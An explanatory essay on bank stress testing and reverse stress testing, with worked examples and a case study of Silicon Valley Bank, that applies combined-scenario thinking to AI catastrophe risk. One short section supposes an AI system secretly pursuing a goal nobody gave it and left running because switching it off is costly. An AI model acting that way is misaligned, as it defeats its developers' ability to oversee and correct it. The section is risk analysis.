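# Reverse Stress Testing and Combined Scenarios: What Bank Regulation Offers the Study of AI Catastrophe

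## What a stress test is, and what changes when it is run backwards

A stress test estimates how an institution would fare under a stated set of bad events. Banks and bank supervisors (the public bodies that oversee banks) run them mostly to find out whether a bank would still have enough capital after something like a deep recession. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts with a bad outcome, usually its own failure, and searches for the events that would cause it. Both tools took their present form after the 2008 financial crisis. They may also be useful outside banking, wherever several dangers could arrive together and do more damage than any of them would alone. Catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) could be such a case.

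### What capital does

A bank borrows most of the money it lends. The rest is its capital, which comes from its owners through the money shareholders paid for their shares and the past profits the bank kept. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against saying that banks "hold" capital, which makes it sound like money set aside. Capital is a source of funding that the bank does not have to repay. When a loan goes bad, the bank's assets and capital shrink by the same amount, and depositors lose nothing. If losses exceed its capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

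A bank covers its routine losses through the interest it charges. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five never to repay. Ignoring its other costs, the bank breaks even by charging slightly more than 5%. If twelve people default one year, the bank's capital absorbs the losses beyond the expected five.

How much capital is enough depends on what the bank has bought with its money. A government bond is safer than a loan to a property developer, so regulators give each type of asset a weight according to its risk. The weighted total is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the usual measure of strength is

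CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

CET1, or common equity Tier 1, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits, and it takes losses before any other kind of capital. Basel III, the international standard, sets a minimum of 4.5% and adds a buffer of 2.5% that banks may run down in bad times. In practice supervisors want more, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* gives a benchmark of around 11% for the UK banking system as a whole. Supervisors measure changes in the ratio in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

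A bank can also fail because it runs out of cash, even while its capital is intact. Depositors can withdraw much of their money at short notice, but borrowers repay their loans over years. If many depositors want their money at once (a run), the bank pays them from its cash and government bonds. When those are gone, it has to sell loans quickly, usually for less than they are worth.

### From scenario to loss, and from loss to scenario

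An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and works forward to its effect on a bank's capital. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated UK banks, described a scenario in May 2009 in which GDP falls by more than 6% from peak to trough, unemployment climbs to just over 12%, house prices halve, and commercial property loses 60% of its value. The tester estimates how many borrowers would default and how much of each loan the bank would fail to recover, marks down the securities the bank trades, and works out what the bank would still earn. The tester may also allow for mitigating actions the bank could take during the stress, such as selling assets or raising new capital. The result is a path for the capital ratio. The FSA checked whether core Tier 1 capital, its forerunner of CET1, would drop below 4% of risk-weighted assets at any time in five years.

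Nobody offers such a scenario as a forecast. The standard phrase, which the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) also uses, is "severe but plausible". (The Basel Committee is the group of supervisors that writes the international standards.)

Let x be a scenario, which gives a value for every risk factor. A risk factor is anything that can change and cause loss, such as unemployment or an interest rate. Let L be the loss function, the rule or model that gives the damage a scenario causes. An ordinary stress test computes L(x) for an x that somebody has chosen. That choice is the test's weakness, because a bank that passes has shown that it would survive x but may know very little about how it would fare in similar scenarios.

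In a reverse test the bank picks a loss ℓ instead, its breaking point, and looks for the scenarios that reach it:

{x : L(x) ≥ ℓ}.

The breaking point might be a breach of the minimum capital ratio, insolvency, or running out of cash. It can also be milder than failure. The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) set it at a fall of 300 basis points in the CET1 ratio.

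A forward stress test gives one loss for each scenario, whereas a reverse test starts from a loss and nearly always finds many scenarios that would produce it. Suppose an invented bank loses £0.3 billion for every extra percentage point of unemployment and £0.5 billion for every 10% off house prices. It would lose £3 billion if unemployment rose ten points with house prices flat, or if house prices fell 60% with no rise in unemployment. It would lose the same amount if unemployment rose five points and house prices fell 30%, or under any other combination whose losses add up to £3 billion. To choose among these scenarios, the bank needs some measure of plausibility, meaning how likely one scenario is compared with another. Here the combined scenario looks the most plausible, since unemployment tends to rise when house prices fall, and neither has to move as far as it would alone.

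In a forward test, a manager who dislikes a harsh scenario can have it softened before anyone runs the test. A reverse test fixes the severity from the start, so people can dispute only how likely the scenarios are and what to do about them.

Like an ordinary stress test, a reverse stress test can still only find routes to failure that L contains. If the model has no term for depositors panicking, the search cannot find a bank run.

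### How both tests came out of the crisis

Banks ran stress tests before 2008, and international rules already required some of them, but the tests did not work well. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that the "severe" scenarios of those years typically produced losses no bigger than one quarter's earnings. Boards and senior managers often dismissed anything more extreme as implausible. Many banks also tested each risk or line of business separately, and few combined the results, so they missed the chance a bank-wide test would have given them to compare judgments across the bank. In some cases, the Basel Committee observes, a bank's retail lenders were cutting back on US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) while its traders were still too optimistic about securities backed by the same mortgages.

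Supervisors took up the forward test during the 2008 financial crisis. On 8 October 2008 the UK authorities announced a £500 billion plan to support the banks. To decide how much capital each bank needed, the FSA used a stress test with some standard assumptions, weighted to suit the individual bank. *UK's Financial Services Authority Statement On Capital Approach Utilised In UK Bank Support Package* (2008), published on 14 November, gives the benchmark as core Tier 1 capital of at least 4% after the stress, and total Tier 1 capital of at least 8%.

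The American test followed in early 2009 and was much more public. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks on the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. They used two scenarios, the consensus forecast and a worse one. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), published by the Federal Reserve, projected losses of about $600 billion over two years under the worse scenario. Loan losses would reach 9.1% of the total lent, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine of the 19 firms had enough capital to absorb these losses. The other ten needed another $185 billion between them, but asset sales, new capital and better earnings had already reduced that to $75 billion when the Federal Reserve published each firm's results in May.

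The reverse test had a slower start. An industry body, the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group, suggested it in August 2008. The Basel Committee recommended it the following May, remarking that before the crisis most senior managers had seen little value in it because the events it considered had only a remote chance of happening. In December 2009 the FSA made it compulsory, giving firms twelve months to prepare (Hamilton, 2010, *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*). The core of the rule, preserved in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing*, is that a firm must "test its business plan to failure" by identifying circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they are.

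### Two shocks that a bank could survive separately

The American test did not address operational, liquidity or reputational risks, as Bernanke (2009) acknowledged in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve four days after the results came out. Liquidity risk includes the danger of a run. Leaving it out matters more because loan losses and runs can make each other worse. Farag and colleagues explain that doubts about a bank's capital can lead creditors to pull their money out, and the hurried sales that follow can cause losses that reduce its capital.

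An invented bank shows how much difference this can make. It has £20 billion in cash and government bonds, which carry a risk weight of zero, and £80 billion in loans, which carry a weight of 50%. Depositors supplied £95 billion and shareholders £5 billion. Its risk-weighted assets are £40 billion, so its CET1 ratio is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. The breaking point in this example is the 4.5% minimum.

Suppose borrowers default and the bank loses £2.5 billion. Its capital ratio stays above the minimum. Now suppose the loans are sound, but a rumour leads depositors to withdraw £30 billion. The bank pays out its £20 billion of liquid assets and must raise another £10 billion by selling loans. Buyers can see that the loans are good, so they pay about 95p in the pound, and the bank loses £0.5 billion on the sale. The bank survives this too, and its capital ratio rises slightly because it now has fewer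 risky assets.

If the defaults and the run happen together, buyers know that the bank's borrowers are defaulting but cannot tell which loans will go next, so they offer 80p per pound of loans. To raise £10 billion, the bank must sell £12.5 billion of loans. The run now costs it £2.5 billion instead of £0.5 billion, and the bank has no capital left.

| What happens | Loss | Capital left | CET1 ratio |
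|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses only | £2.5bn | £2.5bn | 6.5% |
| Run only | £0.5bn | £4.5bn | 12.9% |
| The two separate losses, added on paper | £3.0bn | £2.0bn | 6.0% |
| Both at once | £5.0bn | £0 | 0% |

The third row is the most worrying. A supervisor who carefully tested each shock separately and added up the losses would pass this bank comfortably. Neither test would show the losses that make the bank fail, because they come from the defaults lowering the price of the loans.

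Loan losses and a run are here a jointly fatal combination: a set of conditions that together reach the breaking point although none does so alone. In symbols, with a and b for the two conditions,

L(a) < ℓ and L(b) < ℓ, but L(a and b) ≥ ℓ.

The definition does not require the conditions to make each other worse. Two unrelated losses of £2.5 billion would together also cause this bank to fail. But once somebody has tested each condition separately, their combined effect is easy to check if the losses simply add up, and not if the conditions interact.

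### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

Much of the concern about AI catastrophe falls under three headings. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Conflict means war or acute crisis between states, including a race between them to deploy AI.

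Each of these could be catastrophic by itself. But someone who examines them separately could conclude that the world would probably get through each one, and miss the danger of all three happening together. In an invented case, engineers discover that an AI system is secretly working towards a goal nobody gave it. In calm times, they would switch it off and spend some months finding out why. Elsewhere, two states are in a military standoff, which is frightening, but their leaders have good information and time to talk. If the AI system is running one state's cyber defences during the standoff, however, switching it off would leave the country exposed, so the government keeps it on. If criminals then use another AI system to black out a city, the leaders may well blame the rival state, and they would be relying on a system their engineers no longer trust to advise them on who did it.

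A study of misalignment alone would probably have assumed that the machines could be switched off, and a study of conflict alone would have assumed that each side's machines do what their owners want. Like the bank's 95p price, these assumptions hold in each separate test and fail when the dangers coincide. The story doesn't show how likely such a coincidence is, but it does give a reason to look at combinations. Studying even three routes one at a time leaves out four combinations (three pairs and the full set).

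It is much less clear whether the banks' approach would work here. A bank has capital, so its losses come in a single unit, and its minimum capital ratio lets everyone agree roughly where trouble begins. Its accounts supply much of the loss function. The record of past loan losses is long enough that American supervisors could compare their 2009 estimates with every year back to 1920. AI catastrophe has no such unit and no such record. Some of the method needs little of this, though. The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, allowed firms to rank their scenarios by likelihood without assigning probabilities, and people could do the same for AI on a whiteboard. Which parts of the method carry over to AI, and which depend on things that only banks have?

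## How supervisors combine several shocks in one scenario

A combined scenario describes several risk factors worsening together, with a consistent explanation of why. Most official stress tests use one. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, explains what it expects of banks in paragraphs 66 to 83 of its 2018 guidelines on stress testing. A hypothetical mortgage lender illustrates the steps.

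### From a list of risks to a scenario

The lender first lists the risk factors that could hurt it, such as unemployment, house prices, interest rates and its own borrowing costs. It then changes one factor at a time, by several different amounts, and calculates the loss each time. It tests several amounts because losses often start suddenly once a factor has moved far enough. If borrowers typically put down a fifth of the price, a 10% fall in house prices costs the lender almost nothing, since it can sell the home of anyone who stops paying and recover the whole loan. After a 30% fall, the sale would no longer cover the loan.

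Next comes what the EBA calls a simple multi-factor test. The lender moves two or three factors at once, without yet explaining why they would move together. Its loss on mortgages is roughly

loss = share of borrowers who default × share of each defaulted loan that the lender fails to recover.

Suppose a lender has £100 billion of mortgages. In a normal year 2% of borrowers default, and the lender loses 5% of each of those loans. High unemployment would raise the default rate to 6%, and a fall in house prices would raise the loss on each defaulted loan to 30%.

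| What happens | Borrowers who default | Loss on each defaulted loan | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 2% | 5% | £0.1bn |
| Unemployment only | 6% | 5% | £0.3bn |
| Fall in house prices only | 2% | 30% | £0.6bn |
| Both | 6% | 30% | £1.8bn |

Separately, the two shocks add £0.2 billion and £0.5 billion to the normal loss, but together they add £1.7 billion. A borrower who loses a job in a healthy housing market can sell the house and repay the loan, and a borrower whose house has lost value will usually keep paying while employed. The lender therefore loses most on borrowers who have suffered both shocks.

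The EBA tells banks to stress every material risk factor. Leaving a factor unstressed amounts to predicting that it won't move. A bank that writes a scenario with a deep recession and no change in interest rates is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the central bank would not respond to the recession.

Banks must also state their assumptions about dependence, meaning how far trouble in one risk factor makes trouble in another more likely. For two shocks a and b,

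P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b, given a).

Suppose a surge in unemployment and a crash in house prices each have a one-in-twenty chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is one in 400, and a manager could reasonably call the combination far-fetched. But if half of all surges in unemployment bring a house-price crash, the chance of both is one in 40, which is ten times as high, even though neither shock has become more common.

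The designer then writes a narrative explaining what set off the trouble and how it spread from one risk factor to the next. Writing it out exposes contradictions, such as wages soaring while unemployment doubles, but it also tempts the designer to reject combinations that are merely unusual. The EBA wants banks to explore unusual co-movements instead of dropping them, and the historical data in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* show why. American share prices had three big slumps between 2000 and 2020, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell in all three. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so government bonds gained value in each slump. In 2022, share prices fell by 21% while the ten-year yield climbed from 1.6% to 3.9%, so shares and bonds lost value together. Someone designing a scenario at the end of 2021 could easily have rejected that combination as a mistake.

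Once the scenario's narrative is coherent, the designer sets its severity. The shocks need to be large enough for people to learn something from the scenario, but nobody would believe one that gave every risk factor its worst value on record. Designers mostly use past crises as a guide and adjust for present conditions, since prices that have risen a long way have further to fall.

Feedback effects come next. A bank that has lost capital may lend less or sell assets, and if many banks do so at once, employment and house prices fall further, causing more losses. Feedback is hard to calculate because the losses and the scenario depend on each other, so many testers leave it out or add a rough allowance for it. Finally, the loss function turns the scenario into losses for a particular bank.

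### The Federal Reserve's scenario for 2026

The Federal Reserve tested 32 banks in 2026 against a severe global recession. Its scenario gives values for 28 variables, 16 for the United States and 12 for other countries, in each quarter from the start of 2026 to the start of 2029. The scenario begins when investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks. Share prices collapse within nine months, and companies pay much more to borrow. Households then spend less, employers cut jobs and investment, and property prices fall for two years.

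| Risk factor | End of 2025 | Furthest point in the scenario | How the Federal Reserve set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% | Guide: at least 10% |
| Share prices | | down 58% | Guide: bigger falls after bigger rises |
| House prices | | down 30% | Guide: smaller falls when prices are low relative to incomes |
| Commercial property prices | | down 39% | Guide: a fall of 30% to 45% |
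| Real GDP | | down 4.6% | Model |
| Inflation | 2.8% | 1% | Model |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 3.7% | 0.1% | Model |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.1% | 2.3% | Guide for the fall, model for the recovery |

A guide is a published rule for one variable. Some guides give a formula and others give a range, within which the Federal Reserve in 2026 mostly chose values about two-thirds of the way towards the severe end. Several guides make the scenario harsher after good times. For example, share prices rose 16% during 2025, so they fall further in the 2026 scenario than in the previous year's.

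The model supplies the assumptions about how the shocks move together. It starts with a path for unemployment and derives GDP from it using Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links unemployment to output. A Phillips curve then lowers inflation, because prices rise more slowly when many people are out of work. A Taylor rule, which describes how central banks usually respond, lowers interest rates. Anyone can check each step. But because a jump in unemployment lowers both inflation and interest rates in this model, a recession in which prices soar and the central bank has to raise rates would need different assumptions.

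The Federal Reserve based its assumptions for the foreign economies on a single episode, the 2008 financial crisis. In the scenario, GDP in the euro area, the United Kingdom and Japan ends 2026 about 7.5% below its expected level, because that is how far it had fallen behind by early 2009. The exchange rates also follow that crisis, with the dollar rising about 15% against the euro and the pound and slipping slightly against the yen. This combination is easy to defend as plausible because it has happened, but for the same reason it is little help in seeing how the next crisis could differ from the last.

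Eight banks with large trading operations also face a global market shock. The Federal Reserve reprices the positions they held on 17 October 2025 as if markets had moved violently over one to three months, and counts the whole loss in the first quarter. This shock has a quite different premise from the recession. Investors come to expect lasting high inflation, as in the oil crisis of the 1970s, so commodity prices rise, share prices fall, and short-term and long-term Treasury rates rise sharply. In the 2025 market shock, inflation expectations, commodity prices and Treasury yields all fell.

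Within one official scenario, interest rates fall almost to zero and also rise sharply. These could not both happen at once, and a designer following the EBA's advice on consistent narratives would find the combination hard to defend. The Federal Reserve makes it workable by applying the two stories to different parts of the bank. This lets it test the eight trading banks against rates moving in both directions. Of the other 24 banks, 22 face only falling rates.

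The last component is the failure of a bank's largest counterparty, meaning the firm whose default on derivatives and similar contracts would cost the bank most. It applies to the eight trading banks and to BNY Mellon and State Street, two banks that mainly look after other investors' securities and are subject to the market shock only in this component. Each bank reprices its contracts and the collateral behind them under the market shock before it picks the counterparty. The order matters because a default can cost more after a market crash. Suppose a hedge fund owes a bank $1 billion on a contract and has pledged $1 billion of bonds as collateral. If the fund fails today, the bank keeps the bonds and loses nothing. If markets crash and the fund survives, the bank gains because the contract might now be worth $3 billion to it. But if markets crash and the fund fails before it can pledge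 more collateral, the bank has a $3 billion claim and bonds that may now fetch only $0.8 billion. It loses $2.2 billion, although neither event alone would have caused a loss on this contract.

These scenarios still leave some risks untested. Banks exclude certain governments, approved clearing houses and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund when identifying their largest counterparty, so the scenarios never include the failure of a big clearing house.

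FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that the banks would lose nearly $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans, and that their combined CET1 ratio would drop from 12.8% to 11.2% before partly recovering. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. These figures reflect little feedback between the banks and the economy, because the Federal Reserve published the paths of all 28 variables in February, months before it published the losses, so the banks' troubles could not deepen the recession in the scenario.

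### Changes to the design in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has recently opened up much of this process. In November 2025 it set out a new policy on scenario design, which adds guides for many more variables (Federal Register, 2025). It also published the economic model and the model behind the market shock, and let the public comment on the 2026 scenario before it became final. In earlier years its staff had used a similar model and then adjusted the results by judgment. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) explained that after the comments it had revised the market shock in two places to make it more consistent and plausible. Both revisions made the shock milder, one for a type of mortgage-backed security and the other for some commodities.

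On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said it aimed to increase transparency and make capital requirements less volatile.

Publishing the rules makes it harder for supervisors to pick numbers arbitrarily and lets outsiders catch mistakes, but it also lets banks prepare for the test. The Federal Reserve closed comments on the 2026 scenario on 1 December 2025 and used the banks' balance sheets as of 31 December. A bank that expected a poor result had at least a month to change its holdings, and it could do so without becoming any safer in a different kind of recession.

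### Silicon Valley Bank and the direction nobody tested

Interest rates are the clearest example of a risk factor that can hurt a bank whether it rises or falls. When rates fall, a bank earns less on its loans, but the fixed-rate bonds it already owns gain value, which they lose when rates rise. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a fall in long-term rates can make its scenario harder for one bank and easier for another.

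Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new money into long-dated securities while interest rates were very low. Deposit insurance covered only a small part of its deposits. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, SVB was acutely vulnerable to the "specific combination of rising interest rates and slowing activity in the technology sector".

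Higher rates reduced the value of SVB's securities. The slowdown left the bank's customers short of new investment, so they spent their deposits. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. Together, these were about 85% of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in the 2008 crisis. Regulators closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

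If customers had left their money in the bank, SVB could have held its securities to maturity and been repaid in full, though its profits would have suffered. If interest rates had stayed low, it could have sold securities to pay departing customers without having to announce a large loss. A run that fast might have closed the bank at any level of interest rates, because SVB had not arranged to borrow quickly against its assets, but the losses help explain why the run started.

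SVB's capital showed little sign of trouble. Its CET1 ratio was 12.1% at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve calculates that counting the paper losses on securities classed as available for sale would have lowered it to 10.4%, still far above the minimum. The bank's stress tests showed more signs of trouble, but each covered only part of the danger.

| Test | When it applied to SVB | Rising interest rates? | A deposit run? |
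|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's capital test | Never (first due in 2024) | No: rates fell in the main 2023 scenario | No |
| SVB's own annual capital test | 2014 to 2018 | Unclear | Unclear |
| SVB's interest-rate measures | Since at least 2017 | Yes | No |
| SVB's liquidity tests | Quarterly from the third quarter of 2022 | Unclear | Yes, but a slow one |

Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, which ended SVB's obligation to run its own capital test. From 2022 the bank had to send the Federal Reserve a capital plan for normal and stressful conditions, but a long transition period delayed the supervisors' test.

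One team at SVB measured interest-rate risk by comparing the present value of the bank's assets with that of its deposits and other debts, then recalculating after a jump in rates. Low-interest deposits help a bank in this calculation because it keeps paying customers little while rates elsewhere rise, but only if the customers stay. The results broke SVB's internal limits on and off for years. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the reported risk. They had little evidence for the change, and rising rates usually make deposits leave sooner. The board itself had approved limits only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over a year.

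The liquidity tests did cover large withdrawals, and SVB failed them repeatedly. At the end of August 2022 it was about $18 billion short of the money it would need for 30 days of stress. In October managers changed two assumptions, which cut the modelled need by about $13 billion. They also assumed that much of the money would leave only after the first month. When someone modelled those withdrawals happening earlier, the worst case added $27 billion to withdrawals in the first 30 days, less than depositors took out in one day of the actual run.

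The two sets of calculations had an obvious gap, because neither accounted for how the risks combined. The interest-rate measures made SVB look safe because they assumed depositors would stay. To cover withdrawals if they left, the bank relied on a large stock of securities, which were losing value as rates rose. Supervisors also judged the bank's liquidity adequate, mainly because so much of its balance sheet was in cash and securities.

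The Federal Reserve's detailed account of these tests describes none that combined a sharp rise in interest rates with a run. It mentions a "combined scenario" in the liquidity tests but doesn't describe it. In liquidity testing, that phrase usually means trouble at the bank together with trouble in financial markets, which may or may not include rising rates. Even if this scenario did include them, its slow withdrawals would have hidden much of the danger.

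In June 2022, the Federal Reserve's own analysts listed the banks with the largest paper losses relative to their capital, and SVB was larger than every bank ranked above it. A briefing to the board in February 2023 named SVB as an example of a bank in danger from rising rates. But the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* concedes that the analysts never considered a rapid outflow of deposits.

Under the older rules, SVB would have taken the official test every year from 2020. That might have forced the bank to improve its planning, and the Federal Reserve argues that stricter requirements generally would have made SVB more resilient. But the test was badly suited to finding SVB's weakness. It measured capital and did not include a run, and in a scenario like that of 2023, falling interest rates would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. A better score could therefore have given false reassurance.

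### One scenario or several

Seven months after SVB failed, Barr (2023), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* for adding several exploratory scenarios to the annual test. The journalist Pete Schroeder reported Barr's view that the scenarios and shocks supervisors choose should together cover the main severe but plausible dangers. The Federal Reserve had already added an extra market shock in 2023, with a milder recession and higher inflation than the main one. In 2024 it ran two exploratory scenarios alongside the official test. The Bank of England has used exploratory scenarios since 2015.

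The case for using more than one scenario is strong and doesn't rest only on SVB. Banks differ, so a scenario that hits a credit-card lender hard may barely affect a bank that holds mostly government bonds. A single published scenario also gives every bank a reason to protect itself against the same shocks. If they all succeed, they may all share whatever weakness the scenario misses.

What holds supervisors back most is probably the link to capital. The Federal Reserve turns each bank's result directly into a capital requirement. Let L₁ be the loss in the present scenario and L₂ to Lₖ the losses in some new ones. If the requirement followed the worst result, then because

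max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ) ≥ L₁,

no bank's requirement could ever go down when supervisors added a scenario, and many would go up. Banks would fight every addition. One proposal tries to soften this by running three to five scenarios and averaging the two worst results for each bank.

Averaging the losses from two scenarios can hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose a bank loses half a percentage point of its CET1 ratio when rates fall and four points when they rise. The average is 2.25 points, which is less than the 2.5-point buffer the bank needs anyway, so its exposure to rising rates adds nothing to its capital requirement. The two-year averaging that the Federal Reserve adopted in September could have the same effect when the scenario changes direction from one year to the next. But it would also keep last year's scenario in the calculation, which is a crude way of using two scenarios.

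Exploratory scenarios avoid the fight over capital because their results do not set a bank's capital requirement, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication. Supervisors use them to judge how well banks manage their risks, which leaves supervisors free to try more unusual combinations of shocks. But a bank that does badly faces only criticism, which did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

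Each extra scenario also means more work, since banks and supervisors have to run every portfolio through their models again. Annual public comment adds to this work, because the Federal Reserve must now defend its proposed scenarios to the banks that must pass them. Supervisors also have to choose which scenarios to run. Even if each of the Federal Reserve's 28 variables could only go up or down, there would be about 268 million combinations, ignoring the size and order of the moves. Most of these make no sense, and algorithms can help search the rest, but supervisors will always know less about a bank's weaknesses than its own staff do. Under the rules in force before Congress relaxed them in 2018, SVB would have had to write scenarios around its own weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve thinks this might have helped the bank see them.

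## How a bank works back from its own failure

In a reverse stress test, the bank's own staff write the scenarios. Under the UK rule, a bank defines its breaking point and collects many scenarios that might bring it there. It keeps those in which it would fail even if its managers did everything they could to save it, ranks them by likelihood, and repairs the weaknesses they expose. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that now supervises banks, keeps this rule in its Rulebook in almost the same words the FSA used.

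### Failure before the money runs out

UK regulators set a bank's breaking point at the moment when the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer do business as a result, which comes before it runs out of capital. The PRA's *SYSC 20 Reverse stress testing* gives the examples that most of the firm's trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders might refuse to put in new capital. Either could happen while the firm still has plenty of money. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio was still far above the minimum ten weeks before it closed, so a search for losses big enough to wipe out its capital would have missed the run that caused it to fail.

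Suppose a bank has a CET1 ratio of 12%, and the firms that lend to it overnight would stop if the ratio fell below 9%. If the bank sets its breaking point at the legal minimum of 4.5%, it looks for scenarios that lower the ratio by at least 7.5 percentage points. If it sets the breaking point at 9%, where lenders lose confidence, a fall of just over three points is enough, and many more scenarios would cause that. Nobody publishes the 9% threshold, so the bank has to guess it, and its lenders may not know themselves what would make them leave. Under the guidance accompanying the PRA Rulebook, supervisors can ask a bank for the level of resources at which it thinks it would fail, which at least commits the bank to a number.

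Some failures don't start with money. When insurers asked what would count as failure, the FSA mentioned a supervisor withdrawing the firm's licence and an auditor refusing to approve its accounts. The FSA also let firms begin their search at any of several stages. A firm could start with a cause, such as people in the market noticing that it had lent too much to a risky industry. It could also start with the consequence, that others refuse to deal with it, or with the impact, that it has no new business and its income dries up. In a real failure these happen in that order, but a manager who cannot think of a cause may find it quite easy to describe the week in which nobody will trade with the bank, and then ask what could have led to it.

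### Finding scenarios that lead there

The FSA told firms to start with a wide range of scenarios and narrow them down by elimination. The scenarios had to look three to five years ahead and include both fast and slow failures. For example, a bank might discover a huge internal fraud and lose the market's confidence within days, or it might take so few risks that bolder rivals gradually win its customers. A model with one-year steps would handle the fraud badly, and a test covering only a few months would miss the slow decline.

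The rule also directs firms to consider the failure of a major counterparty, alone or together with wider market disruption. For a subsidiary that depends completely on its parent company, the most obvious scenario is the parent's failure, but the FSA wanted these firms to look for local causes too. This is sensible, because people who have found one obvious route to failure can easily stop looking for others.

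Small firms may do most of this in words, but larger ones need numbers. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) describes how one bank calculates them. For each important type of risk separately, the bank works out how far the risk factors would have to move to breach its minimum capital requirement. It weights these moves by how much each risk matters to its business and combines them into a scenario for the whole bank. Finally, its staff ask what events could produce that scenario.

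The mortgage lender from the previous section shows why the combination matters. It has £100 billion of loans. In a normal year, 2% of borrowers default, and it loses 5% of each defaulted loan. Suppose its breaking point is a loss of £1.5 billion in a year.

| Scenario | Borrowers who default | Loss on each defaulted loan | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment only | 30% | 5% | £1.5bn |
| Fall in house prices only | 2% | 75% | £1.5bn |
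| Half of each move | 16% | 40% | £6.4bn |
| About a fifth of each move | 7.7% | 19.4% | £1.5bn |

Because the losses multiply, about a fifth of each move is enough to break the lender, and half of each causes more than four times the necessary loss. If the losses added up instead, half of each move would bring the lender exactly to its breaking point. A lender that looked only at the first two rows could reasonably conclude that it was safe, since it is hard to imagine 30% of borrowers defaulting in a healthy housing market, but the combination in the last row is much easier to imagine.

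Taking the same fraction of both moves gives only one possible mix. A smaller rise in defaults with a bigger fall in house prices could cause the same loss and be more likely. Optimisation methods can search all the mixes at once, but the UK rule doesn't require these methods.

### Allowing for attempts to save the bank

Managers would not sit still during a crisis. They might cut the dividend, sell a business or borrow from the central bank. The FSA therefore wanted scenarios in which the firm fails even after it has taken every mitigating action available to it. Writing m(x) for the loss that these actions would avoid in scenario x, the bank keeps x only if

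L(x) − m(x) ≥ ℓ.

The value of m depends on the scenario. Selling a subsidiary might restore a whole percentage point of capital in a calm year but almost nothing in a crash, when nobody is buying. Using the calm-year figure for a crash is a worse mistake in a reverse stress test than in an ordinary one, because the scenario may drop off the list and nobody will look at it again. In an ordinary test, the bank underestimates the loss, but people can still see and question it.

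Some firms were puzzled that the FSA wanted them to count mitigating actions before the search and then think up more afterwards. The first step covers actions a firm can already take, and the second adds those it could take if it prepared. Suppose a bank could borrow from the central bank against its loans, but the central bank needs three weeks to check the paperwork. That is too slow for a two-day run, so the run stays on the list of fatal scenarios. If the bank sends in the paperwork this year, the same run may no longer be fatal. Silicon Valley Bank was not ready to borrow quickly enough from its central bank, and a good reverse stress test should expose that kind of gap.

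### Ranking without probabilities

The FSA, which accepted a ranking in place of probabilities, asked for the most likely scenarios among those that end in failure. There is a simple reason why a ranking can work. For any scenario x that ends in failure,

P(x, given failure) = P(x) ÷ P(failure).

Dividing every scenario's probability by the same number doesn't change how the scenarios rank, so a bank can rank its routes to failure without knowing how likely failure is. People can also agree on a ranking when they disagree about the numbers. Two risk managers may both think a cyberattack during a recession is more likely than a huge fraud by the chief executive, even though one puts both probabilities ten times higher than the other does.

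But the rule also requires a firm to act when its risk of failure is unacceptably high compared with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept. A bank can't tell from a ranking whether its risk is that high, because the most likely scenario on the list might have a chance of one in fifty each year or one in fifty thousand. The bank can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but somebody still has to judge whether the danger is worth spending money on.

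The board or senior management has to make that judgment, and must review and approve the test at least once a year. The FSA also expected the board to suggest events that might cause the business to fail, challenge the results and approve changes to the method. Boards before 2008 often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible, so it makes sense to involve them in writing some. Their involvement is also awkward, because directors who approved the business plan have to imagine how it could fail.

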